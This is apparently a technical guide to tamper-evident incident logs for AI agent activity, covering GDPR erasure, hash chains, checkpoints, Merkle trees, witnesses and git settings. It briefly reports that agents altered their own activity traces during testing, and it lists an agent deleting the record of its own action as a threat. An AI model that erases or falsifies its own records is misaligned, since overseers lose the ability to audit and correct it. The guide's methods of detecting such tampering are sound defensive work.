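| 4 | 3 March, 18:20 | `amended` | The backup has restored 1,228 records, and 12 remain lost | 3 March, 18:15 |
| 5 | 3 March, 18:25 | `regraded` | Realised 2 | 3 March, 18:15 |
| 6 | 5 March, 10:30 | `amended` | Three of the 12 were payment instructions, and the payments did not go out | 4 March, 09:00 |
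| 7 | 5 March, 10:45 | `regraded` | Realised 3 | 4 March, 09:00 |

A reader can now look up what the log showed at any moment and what the company has since found to be true of that moment.

| Moment | What the log showed then | What the company now knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 15:00 | No entry | 1,240 records missing, level 4 |
| 3 March, 17:30 | 1,240 records missing, level 4 | The same |
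| 3 March, 20:00 | 12 records lost, level 2 | The same, but 3 of the 12 were payment instructions |
| 4 March, 12:00 | 12 records lost, level 2 | 3 payments missed, level 3 |
| 5 March, 12:00 | 3 payments missed, level 3 | The same |

To fill the middle column, software replays only the events already recorded at that moment. To fill the right-hand column, it replays every event and selects the values that were in effect at that moment.

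If the company had overwritten a single severity field, the field would now contain only a 3. A manager who saw a level 2 incident on 4 March and left it until the next day would appear to have ignored a serious one. The grade was actually too low for nearly 26 hours, because the grader on the evening of 3 March had counted the lost records without checking what they were. The company can fix that weakness in its procedure only if it can see it. An overwritten field would also hide somebody lowering a grade just before an audit.

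### Personal data in a permanent log

The same history that protects the manager may harm someone else. Suppose the engineer had first written that a named colleague deleted the records by hand. An amendment would correct the current view, but anyone who replayed the entry as of 3 March would still read the accusation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, under Article 17, a right to have data erased in certain cases. These include data that a company no longer needs, data that it held unlawfully, and data held on the basis of consent that the person has withdrawn. The company normally has a month to respond. It can keep the data to the extent that it needs them for:

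- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or an official task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it
- legal claims

The second and last exceptions matter most to an incident log. Article 33(5) obliges a company to document every personal data breach, its effects and the remedy, so the company can keep its account of the deletion. If a customer might sue over a missed payment, the company can also keep the evidence about that customer. But the account seldom needs customers' names, and the company can no longer justify keeping the evidence once the time limit for a claim has passed.

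The main official guidance on records that nobody can change is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB adopted the final version on 7 July 2026, and Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports very few changes from the April 2025 draft. The guidelines concern blockchains, which are databases that many parties share and none can quietly alter. The closest equivalent to a company's incident log is a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself. Part of the guidance doesn't apply to that kind of chain, but the EDPB still expects the organisation to ask whether it needs one for personal data.

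The EDPB says that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR, and that a company cannot assume it may keep personal data for as long as the blockchain exists. If the company needs the data for a shorter time, it should write them to the blockchain only in a form that lets it prevent identification later. Corrections are easier, because adding an entry that cancels the earlier one is sometimes enough. In other cases, probably including a false accusation against a named colleague, the right to correction requires erasure.

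### Storing only references

Personal data is easier to erase if it is kept outside the permanent log. The log can refer to a customer as `person-7f3a`, while a separate, ordinary database links that reference to a name. To erase the customer from the log, the company deletes the link. The EDPB likewise recommends storing personal data outside the blockchain wherever possible.

The reference should be random and appear in no other system. If the log used customer numbers, the billing department could still look up the customer after the deletion. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be anonymous to one organisation and personal to another, depending on what each could reasonably find out, including with outside help. The draft is open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on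 anonymisation* (2026). The surrounding details can also identify someone, for example if only one customer had a payment due at 09:00 on 4 March. Staff identifiers in the `author` field are also personal data and need the same care.

A log entry that refers to a separate file usually includes the file's hash. The hash stays in the log after the company deletes the file, so anyone can still test guesses about the file's contents against it. Suppose the deleted file contained only a ten-digit phone number. There are 10 billion possibilities, and a computer that hashes 10 million a second would try them all in under 17 minutes.

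To prevent this, the company can combine the file with a long random number, called a salt, before hashing it, and store the salt with the file, outside the log. Once the company has deleted both, nobody can test a guess against the hash. The EDPB advises using salted hashes or hashes made with a secret key, and says that plain hashes generally don't protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain. It treats even a salted hash as personal data while the company still holds the original. The `sha256` values in the engineer's first log event are plain hashes, which are acceptable for a long technical record but risky for a small file about one person.

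### Leaving a tombstone

If a record already contains personal data, the operator can replace it with a tombstone, a marker that shows where the record was. In Sharif's draft, the tombstone keeps the record's identifier, timestamp and link to the previous record, and adds the deletion date, the reason for the deletion and the type of action the original described. Operators have 30 days to respond to a deletion request in this way.

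A tombstone shows readers that something is missing, which is much better than a silent gap. But it also changes an existing record, so it is an exception to the append-only rule that somebody has to control. The draft stores the original record's hash inside the tombstone, and checking software accepts that hash in place of the missing content, so no hash in the chain covers the tombstone's own text. Anyone able to write tombstones could remove an embarrassing record, give the GDPR as the reason and later alter the stated date, and the chain would still pass the check. Adding a `redacted` event, approved by a second person, solves most of this problem because the log protects it like any other event.

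The draft also claims that a tombstone removes all personal data, yet recommends keeping a plain SHA-256 fingerprint of the erased content where one exists. The fingerprint is mathematically impossible to reverse, as the draft states, but someone could still guess the content, hash the guess and check whether it matches. The EDPB's position on plain hashes also weighs against the claim that no personal data remains.

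### Destroying the key

A company can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key, put only the encrypted text in the log and keep the keys elsewhere. When it destroys a key, that person's data becomes unreadable in every copy of the log, including old backups that would be hard to edit. Nothing in the log changes, so the append-only rule needs no exception.

Encrypted text remains in the log indefinitely, however, and the EDPB warns that even the best encryption will eventually become outdated. Encrypted personal data are still personal data, and destroying the key achieves nothing if somebody has already copied that key. The company also needs a reliable system for managing thousands of keys, and losing one by accident destroys evidence. If one sentence concerns two customers, the company cannot erase it for only one of them.

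*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses "crypto-erasure" for a somewhat different method. aiAuthZ is a gateway that decides whether to allow an agent's tool calls and logs each decision. It encrypts messages, arguments and results under one master key, so destroying that key would erase everyone's data at once. When the retention period ends, the software instead empties the encrypted fields and logs that it did so. The rows keep their decisions and content hashes. The chain still passes its check because it was computed from those parts, not from the encrypted text.

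This leaves less behind than destroying a key, but any plain content hashes that remain carry the risk described above. Kodathala reports that the gateway passed all 58 of its own tests, some of which cover erasure. Those tests show that the software works as designed, but they don't measure whether someone could still identify a person from what remains.

| Method | What somebody removes | What stays in the log |
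|---|---|---|
| References only | The separate file, its salt and the match to a name | A random reference, a hash and the surrounding details |
| Tombstone | The record's content | The record's position, time and hash, and the reason for deletion |
| Key destruction | One person's key | The encrypted text |
| aiAuthZ | The encrypted text | The decision and the content hashes |

For an incident log, combining the first and last methods is probably best. Times, counts, grades and tags go into permanent log events. Free text, such as summaries and inferences, goes into separate files that the events refer to by salted hash. To erase a passage, the company deletes its file and adds a `redacted` event, and replay shows "redacted" where the text used to be. After that, nobody can fully reconstruct what a reader saw on 3 March, but the sequence of grades and decisions survives.

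In the invented case, one of the three customers might ask for erasure in June, after the company has settled the complaint. The company deletes the link between the customer's reference and name, and replaces the database extract with a copy that omits that customer's rows. The copy has a different hash, which the `redacted` event records. The log still shows that 12 records were lost and three payments failed. The company also has to keep a list of erased references so that it can delete the customer's name again if it restores an old backup.

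### Passwords and other secrets

A password or access token in a log needs a different response, because erasing it doesn't help if somebody has already copied it. The first step is to cancel it. The second is to check whether anybody used it after it entered the log, because any such use may be a second incident. The last step is to remove it from the log.

Keeping sensitive data out of the log is more reliable than erasing it later. In aiAuthZ, agents see only the names of secrets, and the gateway inserts the real value into a call after authorising it. An agent that never receives a password can't write it into its activity record, so an engineer can't copy it from there into an entry. To catch other sensitive data, software can scan each new entry for tokens, card numbers and email addresses before adding it to the log. The scan takes less than a second, and the author can still fix the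 text at that point.

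## Making changes to the log detectable

So far, nothing enforces the append-only rule. If the company keeps its log in an ordinary file, anyone who can edit that file can lower a severity grade without adding a `regraded` event, and the replay software will display the lower grade as though it had always been there. How much protection the log needs depends on who might do this.

| Who | What they can change | What they might do |
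|---|---|---|
| A careless editor | The log file | Correct a spelling mistake and save over an earlier event |
| The agent | Anything its account can write to | Remove the record of its own action |
| An administrator | Every file and account on the company's systems | Delete an embarrassing event and cover the traces |
| The company | All of that, plus its signing keys and backups | Give a regulator or a court a more flattering version |

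An intruder who takes over an account can do whatever its owner can. The table includes the agent because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered their own traces during testing.

File permissions protect the log from careless editors and most agents. Staff and agents send new events to a small program, and only that program can write to the file. But an administrator can change the permissions, and the company can alter its own file. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from altering digital records, so they aim to make alterations detectable.

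### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each log event covers both that event and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th log event, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(i) is the stored hash. The first event has no predecessor, so h(0) is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the log contains only the first five events of the invented case. An administrator changes the realised severity in event 3 from 4 to 2, so that the incident never appears to have been a major one. Checking software then recomputes all five hashes from the beginning. (These hashes are invented and cut to four characters.)

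| Event | What it records | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deletion | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | The account disabled | 07e9 | 07e9 |
| 3 | Realised severity, changed from 4 to 2 | d35b | 6f20 |
| 4 | 1,228 records restored | 92c8 | b17d |
| 5 | Realised severity 2 | 5e04 | c8a3 |

Event 3 fails the check because its content changed. Events 4 and 5 also fail, although nobody edited them, because each hash depends on the one before it. The first mismatch shows where the change was.

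If the administrator also replaces the last three stored hashes with the recomputed ones, every hash matches and the software reports an intact log. Computing a hash requires no password or key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every later hash, and even a million would take only seconds. Deleting events 4 and 5 is even easier, because the remaining hashes still match. A hash chain kept in one place can therefore reveal changes by a careless editor, or by an agent that overwrites a line without updating the hashes, but not changes by a competent administrator.

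Harmless differences can also cause a hash mismatch, for example when two programs save the same JSON event with its fields in a different order. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recommends a fixed format for each type of evidence, with rules for details such as field order, character encoding and timestamps. Hashing the exact bytes stored in the incident log, and never reformatting them, can avoid most of the problem.

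### Checkpoints held outside the company

The administrator's repair fails if somebody else knows what the last hash used to be. A checkpoint contains the number of log events and the latest hash, and the company sends it to a party it doesn't control, such as its outside auditor. Suppose the logging program emailed "5 events, 5e04" to the auditor at 18:30 on 3 March. The repaired chain ends in c8a3, so it doesn't match the checkpoint. If the administrator had deleted events 4 and 5 instead, the number of events would be wrong. The auditor learns how many events the log contains but not what is in them.

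A checkpoint protects only the events that came before it. Until the next checkpoint, somebody could rewrite later events without leaving a trace. If a log receives 48 events spread evenly over a day, daily checkpoints leave up to 48 events exposed at a time, while hourly checkpoints leave up to 2. In the invented case, a checkpoint at midnight would have left all five of that day's events exposed for most of the evening.

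Checkpoints can't make new events trustworthy, because an intruder who controls the machine that writes the log can add false events with valid hashes. Checkpoints also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

Somebody also has to check the log against the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will check a particular event or checkpoint. The recipient should know when to expect the next checkpoint, because a company could otherwise send it late to gain time to rewrite its log.

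### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain between two checkpoints, an auditor needs every event in between. That is easy for a few hundred events but cumbersome for millions. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one randomly chosen event belongs to a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Their design reduced this to 3 kilobytes with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

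The tree below has the same shape as a worked example in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an experimental specification for public logs of websites' security certificates. The tree's seven records are the events of the invented case.

```
                 root
               /      \
             /          \
            k            l
          /   \        /   \
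         g     h      i     \
        / \   / \    / \     \
       a   b c   d  e   f     j
       |   | |   |  |   |     |
event  1   2 3   4  5   6     7
```

Each letter at the bottom is the hash of one event. Each letter higher up is the hash of the two below it, so h is the hash of c and d together. The company uses the root as its checkpoint.

An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular event is in the log. For event 4, the company supplies the event itself and the hashes c, g and l. The reader then takes four steps:

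1. Hash event 4 to get d.
2. Hash c and d together to get h.
3. Hash g and h together to get k.
4. Hash k and l together, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the company had altered event 4, the first step and every step after it would give a different hash. The reader can check this without seeing the other six events.

A **consistency proof** shows that the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the auditor received a checkpoint at 17:30 on 3 March, when the log had three events, and another on 5 March, when it had seven. The company supplies the hashes c, d, g and l. The auditor hashes g with c, which should give the old root, then hashes c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first three events are the same in both versions. If somebody had altered event 3 between the two checkpoints,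 the old root would require the original c and the new root a different c, so no set of hashes would pass both tests.

These proofs stay small because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. An inclusion proof takes about one hash per level (*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, 2019). A million events need 20 levels (2^20 is 1,048,576), and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

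Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype could add 1,750 events a second to a log on one processor core, and 10,500 if other machines handled the signatures. Their design also lets the log's keeper delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted, which could be useful for activity records with a fixed retention period.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest company could keep two versions of its log. For example, event 3 could have severity 4 in the version it sends to its insurer and severity 2 in the version it sends to the regulator. Each version has valid hashes, its own checkpoints and valid proofs, so neither reader can find a fault in its own copy. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat the auditing in their specification, and that users must therefore treat each certificate log as a trusted third party.

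If the insurer and the regulator compare checkpoints, the two roots won't match. The company also has to maintain both versions indefinitely, because each reader expects every later checkpoint to include what came before. If the company signed its checkpoints, it can plausibly disown one only by claiming that somebody broke into its systems.

Readers may never compare checkpoints, so outside witnesses can do it for them. A witness receives each checkpoint with a consistency proof, compares it with the last one it saw from that log, and countersigns it if the log has only grown. Its first signature proves little because it has no earlier checkpoint to compare. After that, it will refuse to sign a checkpoint from a conflicting version of the log.

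Before accepting a checkpoint, readers need signatures from more than half the witnesses. If they accepted a single signature, the company could send each version of the log to a different witness. If they require two signatures from three witnesses, two versions would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. Requiring a larger majority allows for more dishonest witnesses. If readers require four signatures from five witnesses, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions, so the check still works if two are dishonest.

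Transparency.dev, a project that publishes tools for such logs, points out that witnesses don't judge what is in the log. They would countersign a log in which an engineer had falsely accused a colleague of deleting the records.

Running a witnessed log is becoming easier but is not yet routine. In an August Internet-Draft, Mih (2026) proposes a format for logs that a company keeps on its own machines, sending only the checkpoints to witnesses. Valsorda describes using publicly available tools to add a transparency log to an existing keyserver (a directory of encryption keys). However, transparency.dev describes its current public witnesses as staging (test) services and says its production witness is still in preparation.

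### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

Anyone can compute a hash, but only the holder of a private key can produce a signature that matches the public key. If the logging program signs checkpoints with a key that the administrator can't use, the administrator can't produce a convincing replacement checkpoint. If engineers sign their own log events, nobody else can write events in their name, though an administrator could still delete them. Signatures do little to stop the company from rewriting the log, because it can sign the new version with its own keys. They mainly help once an auditor holds a signed checkpoint, because the signature makes it hard for the company to deny having sent it.

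A timestamping authority is an outside service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. According to Brömme, an outside record like this shows that a document existed in a particular form no later than the recorded time. It doesn't show who wrote the document or whether it is true. On 5 March, neither the administrator nor the company could get a timestamp dated 3 March for a rewritten event, unless the authority colluded. But unlike a witness, the authority doesn't compare one hash with the next, so a company that expected trouble could have two versions timestamped on the same evening and later produce whichever suited it.

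Write-once storage prevents changes instead of only exposing them. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance for teams that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends a storage setting called Object Lock in Compliance mode for logs that must serve as evidence. In this mode, even the account's administrator can't delete or overwrite a stored version before a set date. Somebody can still upload a newer version, and readers may open that one by default. The company should therefore record which version each checkpoint covers.

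This protection depends on the storage provider. Crosby and Wallach similarly object that the security of append-only hardware depends on the device working correctly. Some products enforce the restriction in software on ordinary disks, and an insider with physical access could bypass it.

Write-once storage preserves the original entry, which none of the hash-based methods can do. If someone changes the grade of event 3, a hash can reveal the change but can't recover the original grade, which the protected copy still contains. This permanence conflicts with the duty to erase personal data, so names and free text should stay out of write-once storage unless the lock expires before the company has to erase them.

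### What two recent systems cost to run

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measures how much these protections slow down an agent's activity log. Its system records each tool call, links the records in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 records, and publishes a checkpoint for each tree on a blockchain. The paper adds one layer at a time and tests each version on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 events.

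| Version | Median time per event | Time exceeded by 1% of events | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 microseconds | 0.03 milliseconds | 272 bytes |
| Structured events in a compact format | 6.0 microseconds | 0.01 milliseconds | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 0.08 milliseconds | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
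| With blockchain checkpoints | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

Compared with a plain log, the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the added amounts as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals. Both times are tiny next to a typical database query or web request. The occasional delays occur because the system builds a tree and signs a blockchain transaction at every hundredth event. They don't include the time to send the transaction over the network. On 38 events from real coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds at the median.

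Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last event, which had no later event to expose the change. Adding Merkle trees caught these too. Only the setup with outside checkpoints detected a second, internally consistent version of the log. The hash chain's results depend on later hashes being left unchanged, so they show how well it would catch a careless editor but are little evidence of whether it would catch an administrator who repairs the chain.

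*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a simpler proof of concept. Its small Python library writes one JSON record per line, chains the records with SHA-256, and has a function that checks the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The library records approvals and other human decisions in the same file as technical events, which would suit an incident log. The paper describes the overhead as modest but gives no measurements.

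Ojewale and colleagues also say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but the five-event example showed that the chain alone can't reveal whether somebody has removed the last few records or recomputed the hashes. They suggest signatures, write-once storage, and outside timestamping or transparency services for stronger protection, but their checking function covers only the chain.

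### Is a blockchain worth using?

Blockchain anchoring means publishing a checkpoint on a blockchain, usually a public one that no single party controls. Only the hash is published, and the log stays with the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, at one event a second, on Ethereum and on a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum.

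| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These estimates combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees and an assumed Ethereum price of $2,500, so real costs will vary. At the same rates, one checkpoint a day would cost about $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than $1 on a layer 2 network.

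The best argument for a blockchain is that two organisations may have a dispute without having agreed on a neutral party to hold their checkpoints. For example, one company's agent might give a task to another company's agent, which then deletes something. A public blockchain lets either company, or a court, check a record against a checkpoint that neither company can change. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

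Even with a blockchain, readers still depend on the company. The company tells them which blockchain address belongs to the log, so a dishonest company could publish two versions from two addresses and give different readers different addresses. The company also has to keep the log itself, because nobody can reconstruct an incident from a hash if the records are lost. Finally, it has to look after the key that authorises the transactions.

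Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test their system against signed checkpoints or a timestamping service, so there is no experimental evidence that a blockchain works better. Brömme, who also argues for blockchain anchoring, agrees that timestamping services and transparency logs can support the same kind of evidence if the operator states clearly whom readers have to trust. The most important requirement is to keep the checkpoint outside the control of anyone who might rewrite the log, and an auditor's mailbox meets it for most incident logs.

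### What a small log needs

A company with three incidents a week and seven log events for each would write about 1,100 events a year. At a kilobyte each, that is roughly one megabyte. An auditor can download the whole log and recompute every hash in under a second, so Merkle trees would add complexity for no benefit. The following routine is enough:

1. Allow only the logging program to write to the log, and have it add a chained hash to every event.
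2. After each event, send the number of events and the latest hash to an outside party, such as the auditor. Send a checkpoint every Monday as well, so that a missing one is noticeable even in a quiet week.
3. Copy each event to write-once storage, in an account that the log's administrator doesn't manage.
4. Every quarter, have somebody who doesn't maintain the log recompute the chain and compare it with the outside party's copies of the checkpoints. The company's own copies prove nothing, because an administrator could have changed them too.
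5. If anything doesn't match, open an entry for an unexplained anomaly and compare the log with the write-once copy. The cause may be a software fault.

At this volume, the second step produces about 22 short messages a week, which software can send automatically. The routine would expose a careless editor, whether the agent or an administrator, and make it hard for the company to rewrite anything the auditor already has a checkpoint for. It would not stop the company from showing a different version to someone who never talks to the auditor. If the log is likely to become evidence in a dispute, the company should send signed checkpoints to each party that may rely on it and explain how to compare them.

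Activity records justify more elaborate protection because they are so numerous. If each of the company's 500 daily tasks produces 50 records, the log will hold over 9 million after a year. With a Merkle tree, the company could prove to a customer that a record was in the log by supplying the record and 24 hashes (768 bytes), without disclosing anybody else's records.

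## Keeping the incident log in a git repository

A small log needs software that chains hashes together and copies every event to another machine. Git already does both, so a git repository (a folder whose history git keeps) is a reasonable place to keep the log. Git protects each saved state of the log well, but it does little to protect the branch name, which marks the current state.

### How git stores an event

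Suppose the log keeps each event in its own file, and the first event of the invented case is `incidents/INC-2026-0007/0001-opened.json`. When the engineer saves it, git takes four steps:

1. It hashes the file's content, with a short header, and stores the content under that hash. *Secrets Revealed* has an example that anyone can repeat: a file containing only the word "sweet" gets a hash that begins aa823728, whatever the file's name.
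2. It makes a list for each folder, called a tree, with the name and hash of every file and subfolder. It hashes each tree as well.
3. It creates a commit, which contains the hash of the top folder's tree, the hash of the previous commit (the parent), the author's name and email address, the dates and a message. The commit's own hash becomes its name.
4. It moves the branch to the new commit. A branch, usually called `main`, is a name attached to a single commit hash.

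Changing one character of event 3 changes the hashes of its file, every folder above it, the commit that contains them, and all later commits. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes git's folder objects, called trees, as a Merkle tree over the repository's data. The parent hashes link the commits like a hash chain.

### Why an append-only store can still lose its history

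Courtès (2022), in a paper on the software distribution Guix, calls git "append-only", meaning that people only ever add commits. Git users can still rewrite history, and do so every day, because branches are an exception. Courtès notes that git keeps branches outside the store in which each item's name is its hash.

Suppose each event of the invented case is one commit, and an administrator wants event 3 to show a realised severity of 2 instead of 4. The administrator can't change commit 3, but can create new versions of commits 3, 4 and 5 and point `main` at the new commit 5.

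```
1 --- 2 --- 3 --- 4 --- 5       no branch leads here any more
       \
        3' -- 4' -- 5'          main
```

Git detects no error in either line, since every hash in both is correct. Anyone who downloads the repository for the first time gets only the lower line. If an engineer already had an earlier copy, Git would show a "forced update" notice at the next download, but the engineer could easily miss it.

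The old commits don't last either. According to Git's documentation, routine clean-up deletes commits that nothing refers to once they are two weeks old. They usually last longer on an engineer's computer, because git keeps a local record of where each branch has pointed, called the reflog. Its entries expire by default after 90 days, or after 30 if they refer to abandoned commits. Servers usually don't keep a reflog by default. The original commits of 3 March could therefore disappear from the server as early as 17 March, and from an engineer's updated copy as early as about 2 April.

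So the commits are append-only, but the branch isn't until somebody makes it so.

### What git adds to the log

Git can list everything that changed between any two commits. If each event has its own file, an auditor can compare the last commits of two quarters to see which events staff added in between and whether anyone edited or deleted an existing file.

Most teams also use a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab, where a colleague can review a proposed change before it joins `main`. Review suits events that lower a grade, close an entry or remove content. The event that opens an entry should not require review, because that would delay the engineer's note at 16:52.

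Everyone who downloads the repository normally gets a copy of its whole history, and comparing copies has exposed tampering before. Yelgundhalli and colleagues describe an attack on the Linux kernel before the project used git. Somebody slipped malicious code into a secondary copy of the source, and a contributor noticed that the primary copy didn't contain the change.

### What the history does not prove

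Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the author's computer and doesn't check them. In March 2021, two malicious commits appeared in the source code of the programming language PHP under the names of two of its maintainers. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) reports that the project's investigation pointed to a compromise of its server rather than of either maintainer's account. GitHub matches commits to user accounts by email address, and *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) found that it does so even when nobody has confirmed that the address belongs to the account's owner.

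The dates also come from the author's computer, so a commit dated 3 March may have been made on 5 March. But a commit contains its parent's hash, which proves that it was made after the parent.

A digital signature ties a commit to a key but doesn't prove when the commit was signed. Courtès points out that the time inside a signature is easy to forge. Readers also need to know which keys to accept. Yelgundhalli and colleagues note that git can sign with several kinds of key but has no way to distribute or manage the list of trusted ones.

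Signing commits doesn't prevent someone from removing the latest ones from a branch. If whoever runs the server moved `main` back from commit 7 to commit 5, the missed payments would disappear from the log, and every remaining signature would still be valid. The repository has no record of who moved the branch or which commit it should point to.

Moving a git tag to a different commit can do serious damage by itself. In March 2025, an attacker used a leaked access token to redirect almost every version tag of tj-actions/changed-files, a tool used by about 23,000 repositories, to one malicious commit.

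A git history may have gaps even if nobody has tampered with it. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018) traced Android's security rules through their git history. It warns that the study may have missed important parts of that history because contributors can rearrange their commits into a single sequence or combine several into one. In an incident log, three drafts of a summary might likewise appear as one commit.

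### How rarely people sign commits

Sharma and Kancherla examined 869,437 commits from April 2020 to December 2024 in 60 popular open-source repositories. A third had a valid signature. But GitHub automatically signs commits that people make on its website, and bots make many others. Excluding both left 399,520 commits, of which 9.65% had a valid signature.

| Kind of project | Commits with a valid signature | People with at least one such commit |
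|---|---|---|
| Security | 28.35% | 18.48% |
| Web development | 12.77% | 10.67% |
| Databases | 5.95% | 6.38% |
| Machine learning | 2.55% | 4.75% |

The database project Redis had 2,784 validly signed commits, but only one remained after the researchers excluded those made by bots or through GitHub's website. A "Verified" label on GitHub may therefore mean only that GitHub signed the commit.

Signing rose after GitHub introduced its labels in 2021, but fell from 2023 in three of the four kinds of project. Sharma and Kancherla couldn't explain the fall, but they suspect that many people don't know about signing or find the keys hard to set up. Signing may be more common in private repositories because companies can require it, but a company that only recommends it should expect few signatures.

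### SHA-1 and the move to SHA-256

Git has identified its contents by SHA-1, an older hash function, since 2005. Researchers have since produced collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. Someone who prepared such a pair could get one file accepted and later swap it for the other. The danger to an incident log is limited, because the published collisions don't let anyone write a new text that matches the hash of an event a colleague has already recorded. Git also checks for the known kinds of collision. But signing a commit doesn't remove the weakness, because the signature ultimately covers SHA-1 hashes, as Courtès explains.

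Git has been slow to move from SHA-1 to SHA-256. Help Net Security's *Git 2.51* reports that the 2.51 release still created SHA-1 repositories by default. Git's list of planned changes includes making SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, with no release date. In September 2025 the developer brian m. carlson, in *When should we release Git 3.0?*, recalled a plan to release 3.0 in about a year. He estimated that making SHA-1 and SHA-256 repositories work together would take 200 to 400 sets of code changes, of which about 100 were ready. A year later, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*, the latest stable version was 2.55.0 and work on a separate 3.0 branch had not begun.

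The other obstacle is limited support for SHA-256 repositories at hosting services. A June 2024 message on the Git mailing list mentioned experimental support at GitLab, but its author knew of none at GitHub. A company that runs its own server can already create a SHA-256 repository, but should first test whether its other tools can read one.

A company that has to stay with SHA-1 can put its own SHA-256 hashes inside the event files, as in the hash chain described earlier. Bitcoin Core, the main software for the Bitcoin network, similarly writes a stronger hash of the whole folder tree into its signed commits. Courtès judged this method too slow for Guix, which receives over a thousand commits a month. An incident log with about 90 commits a month wouldn't have that problem.

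### A set-up in seven steps

**1. Each event has its own file.** If all events shared a file, two engineers adding lines at the same time would cause a conflict, and software would have to examine each change to tell an addition from an edit. With separate files, any change to an existing event file breaks the append-only rule. Numbering the files also reveals when two people both try to write event 4.

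**2. Reject edits to old files automatically.** Protecting the branch isn't enough, because an ordinary new commit can change an old file. The original stays in the history, but anyone who opens the current version reads the new text. This check compares the last accepted commit, `$old`, with the proposed one, `$new`:

```sh
git merge-base --is-ancestor "$old" "$new" || exit 1
edited=$(git diff --no-renames --diff-filter=a --name-only \
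  "$old" "$new" -- incidents/) || exit 1
[ -z "$edited" ]
```

The first command rejects a proposal that doesn't build on the accepted history. The second lists existing event files that the proposal edits, renames or deletes, and the last line accepts the proposal only if that list is empty. The company should keep the check outside the log's repository, because otherwise a proposal could change both the check and an event file.

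**3. Forbid forced updates and deletion of the branch.** A forced update moves a branch to a commit that doesn't build on the present one. By default, a git server that a company sets up for itself usually accepts forced updates. Refusing them is of little use without refusing deletion as well. Krüger (2008), in *Introduce receive.denyDeletes*, explains that people could otherwise get the same result by deleting the branch and creating it again. On a company's own server, these settings enforce both rules, turn on the reflog and stop routine clean-up from deleting anything:

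```sh
git config receive.denyNonFastForwards true
git config receive.denyDeletes true
git config core.logAllRefUpdates always
git config gc.reflogExpire never
git config gc.reflogExpireUnreachable never
git config gc.pruneExpire never
```

Hosting services offer the first two rules under names such as "branch protection".

**4. Agents should not have write access to the log.** The clean-up agent in the invented case commits its scripts to git, so it has a credential for the team's code repository. The log therefore needs a separate repository that this credential can't access. Agents can still send draft entries to the logging program.

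**5. The log should require signed commits and keep a list of accepted keys.** Guix keeps its list of authorised keys in the repository and has a good rule for using it. A commit counts as authentic only if its signing key is on the list in every parent commit, so nobody can add their own key and use it in the same commit. Readers still have to get the first trusted commit from a reliable source. Guix's checking command works on any git repository and handles at least 600 commits a second, so checking a year of the incident log would take about two seconds.

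In almost two years of signature checks on Guix commits, one developer accidentally published a commit signed with an unauthorised key. Everyone who tried to update noticed at once, and the project removed the commit by moving the branch back. An incident log that forbids moving the branch back can't be corrected this way, so the server should check signatures before it accepts a commit.

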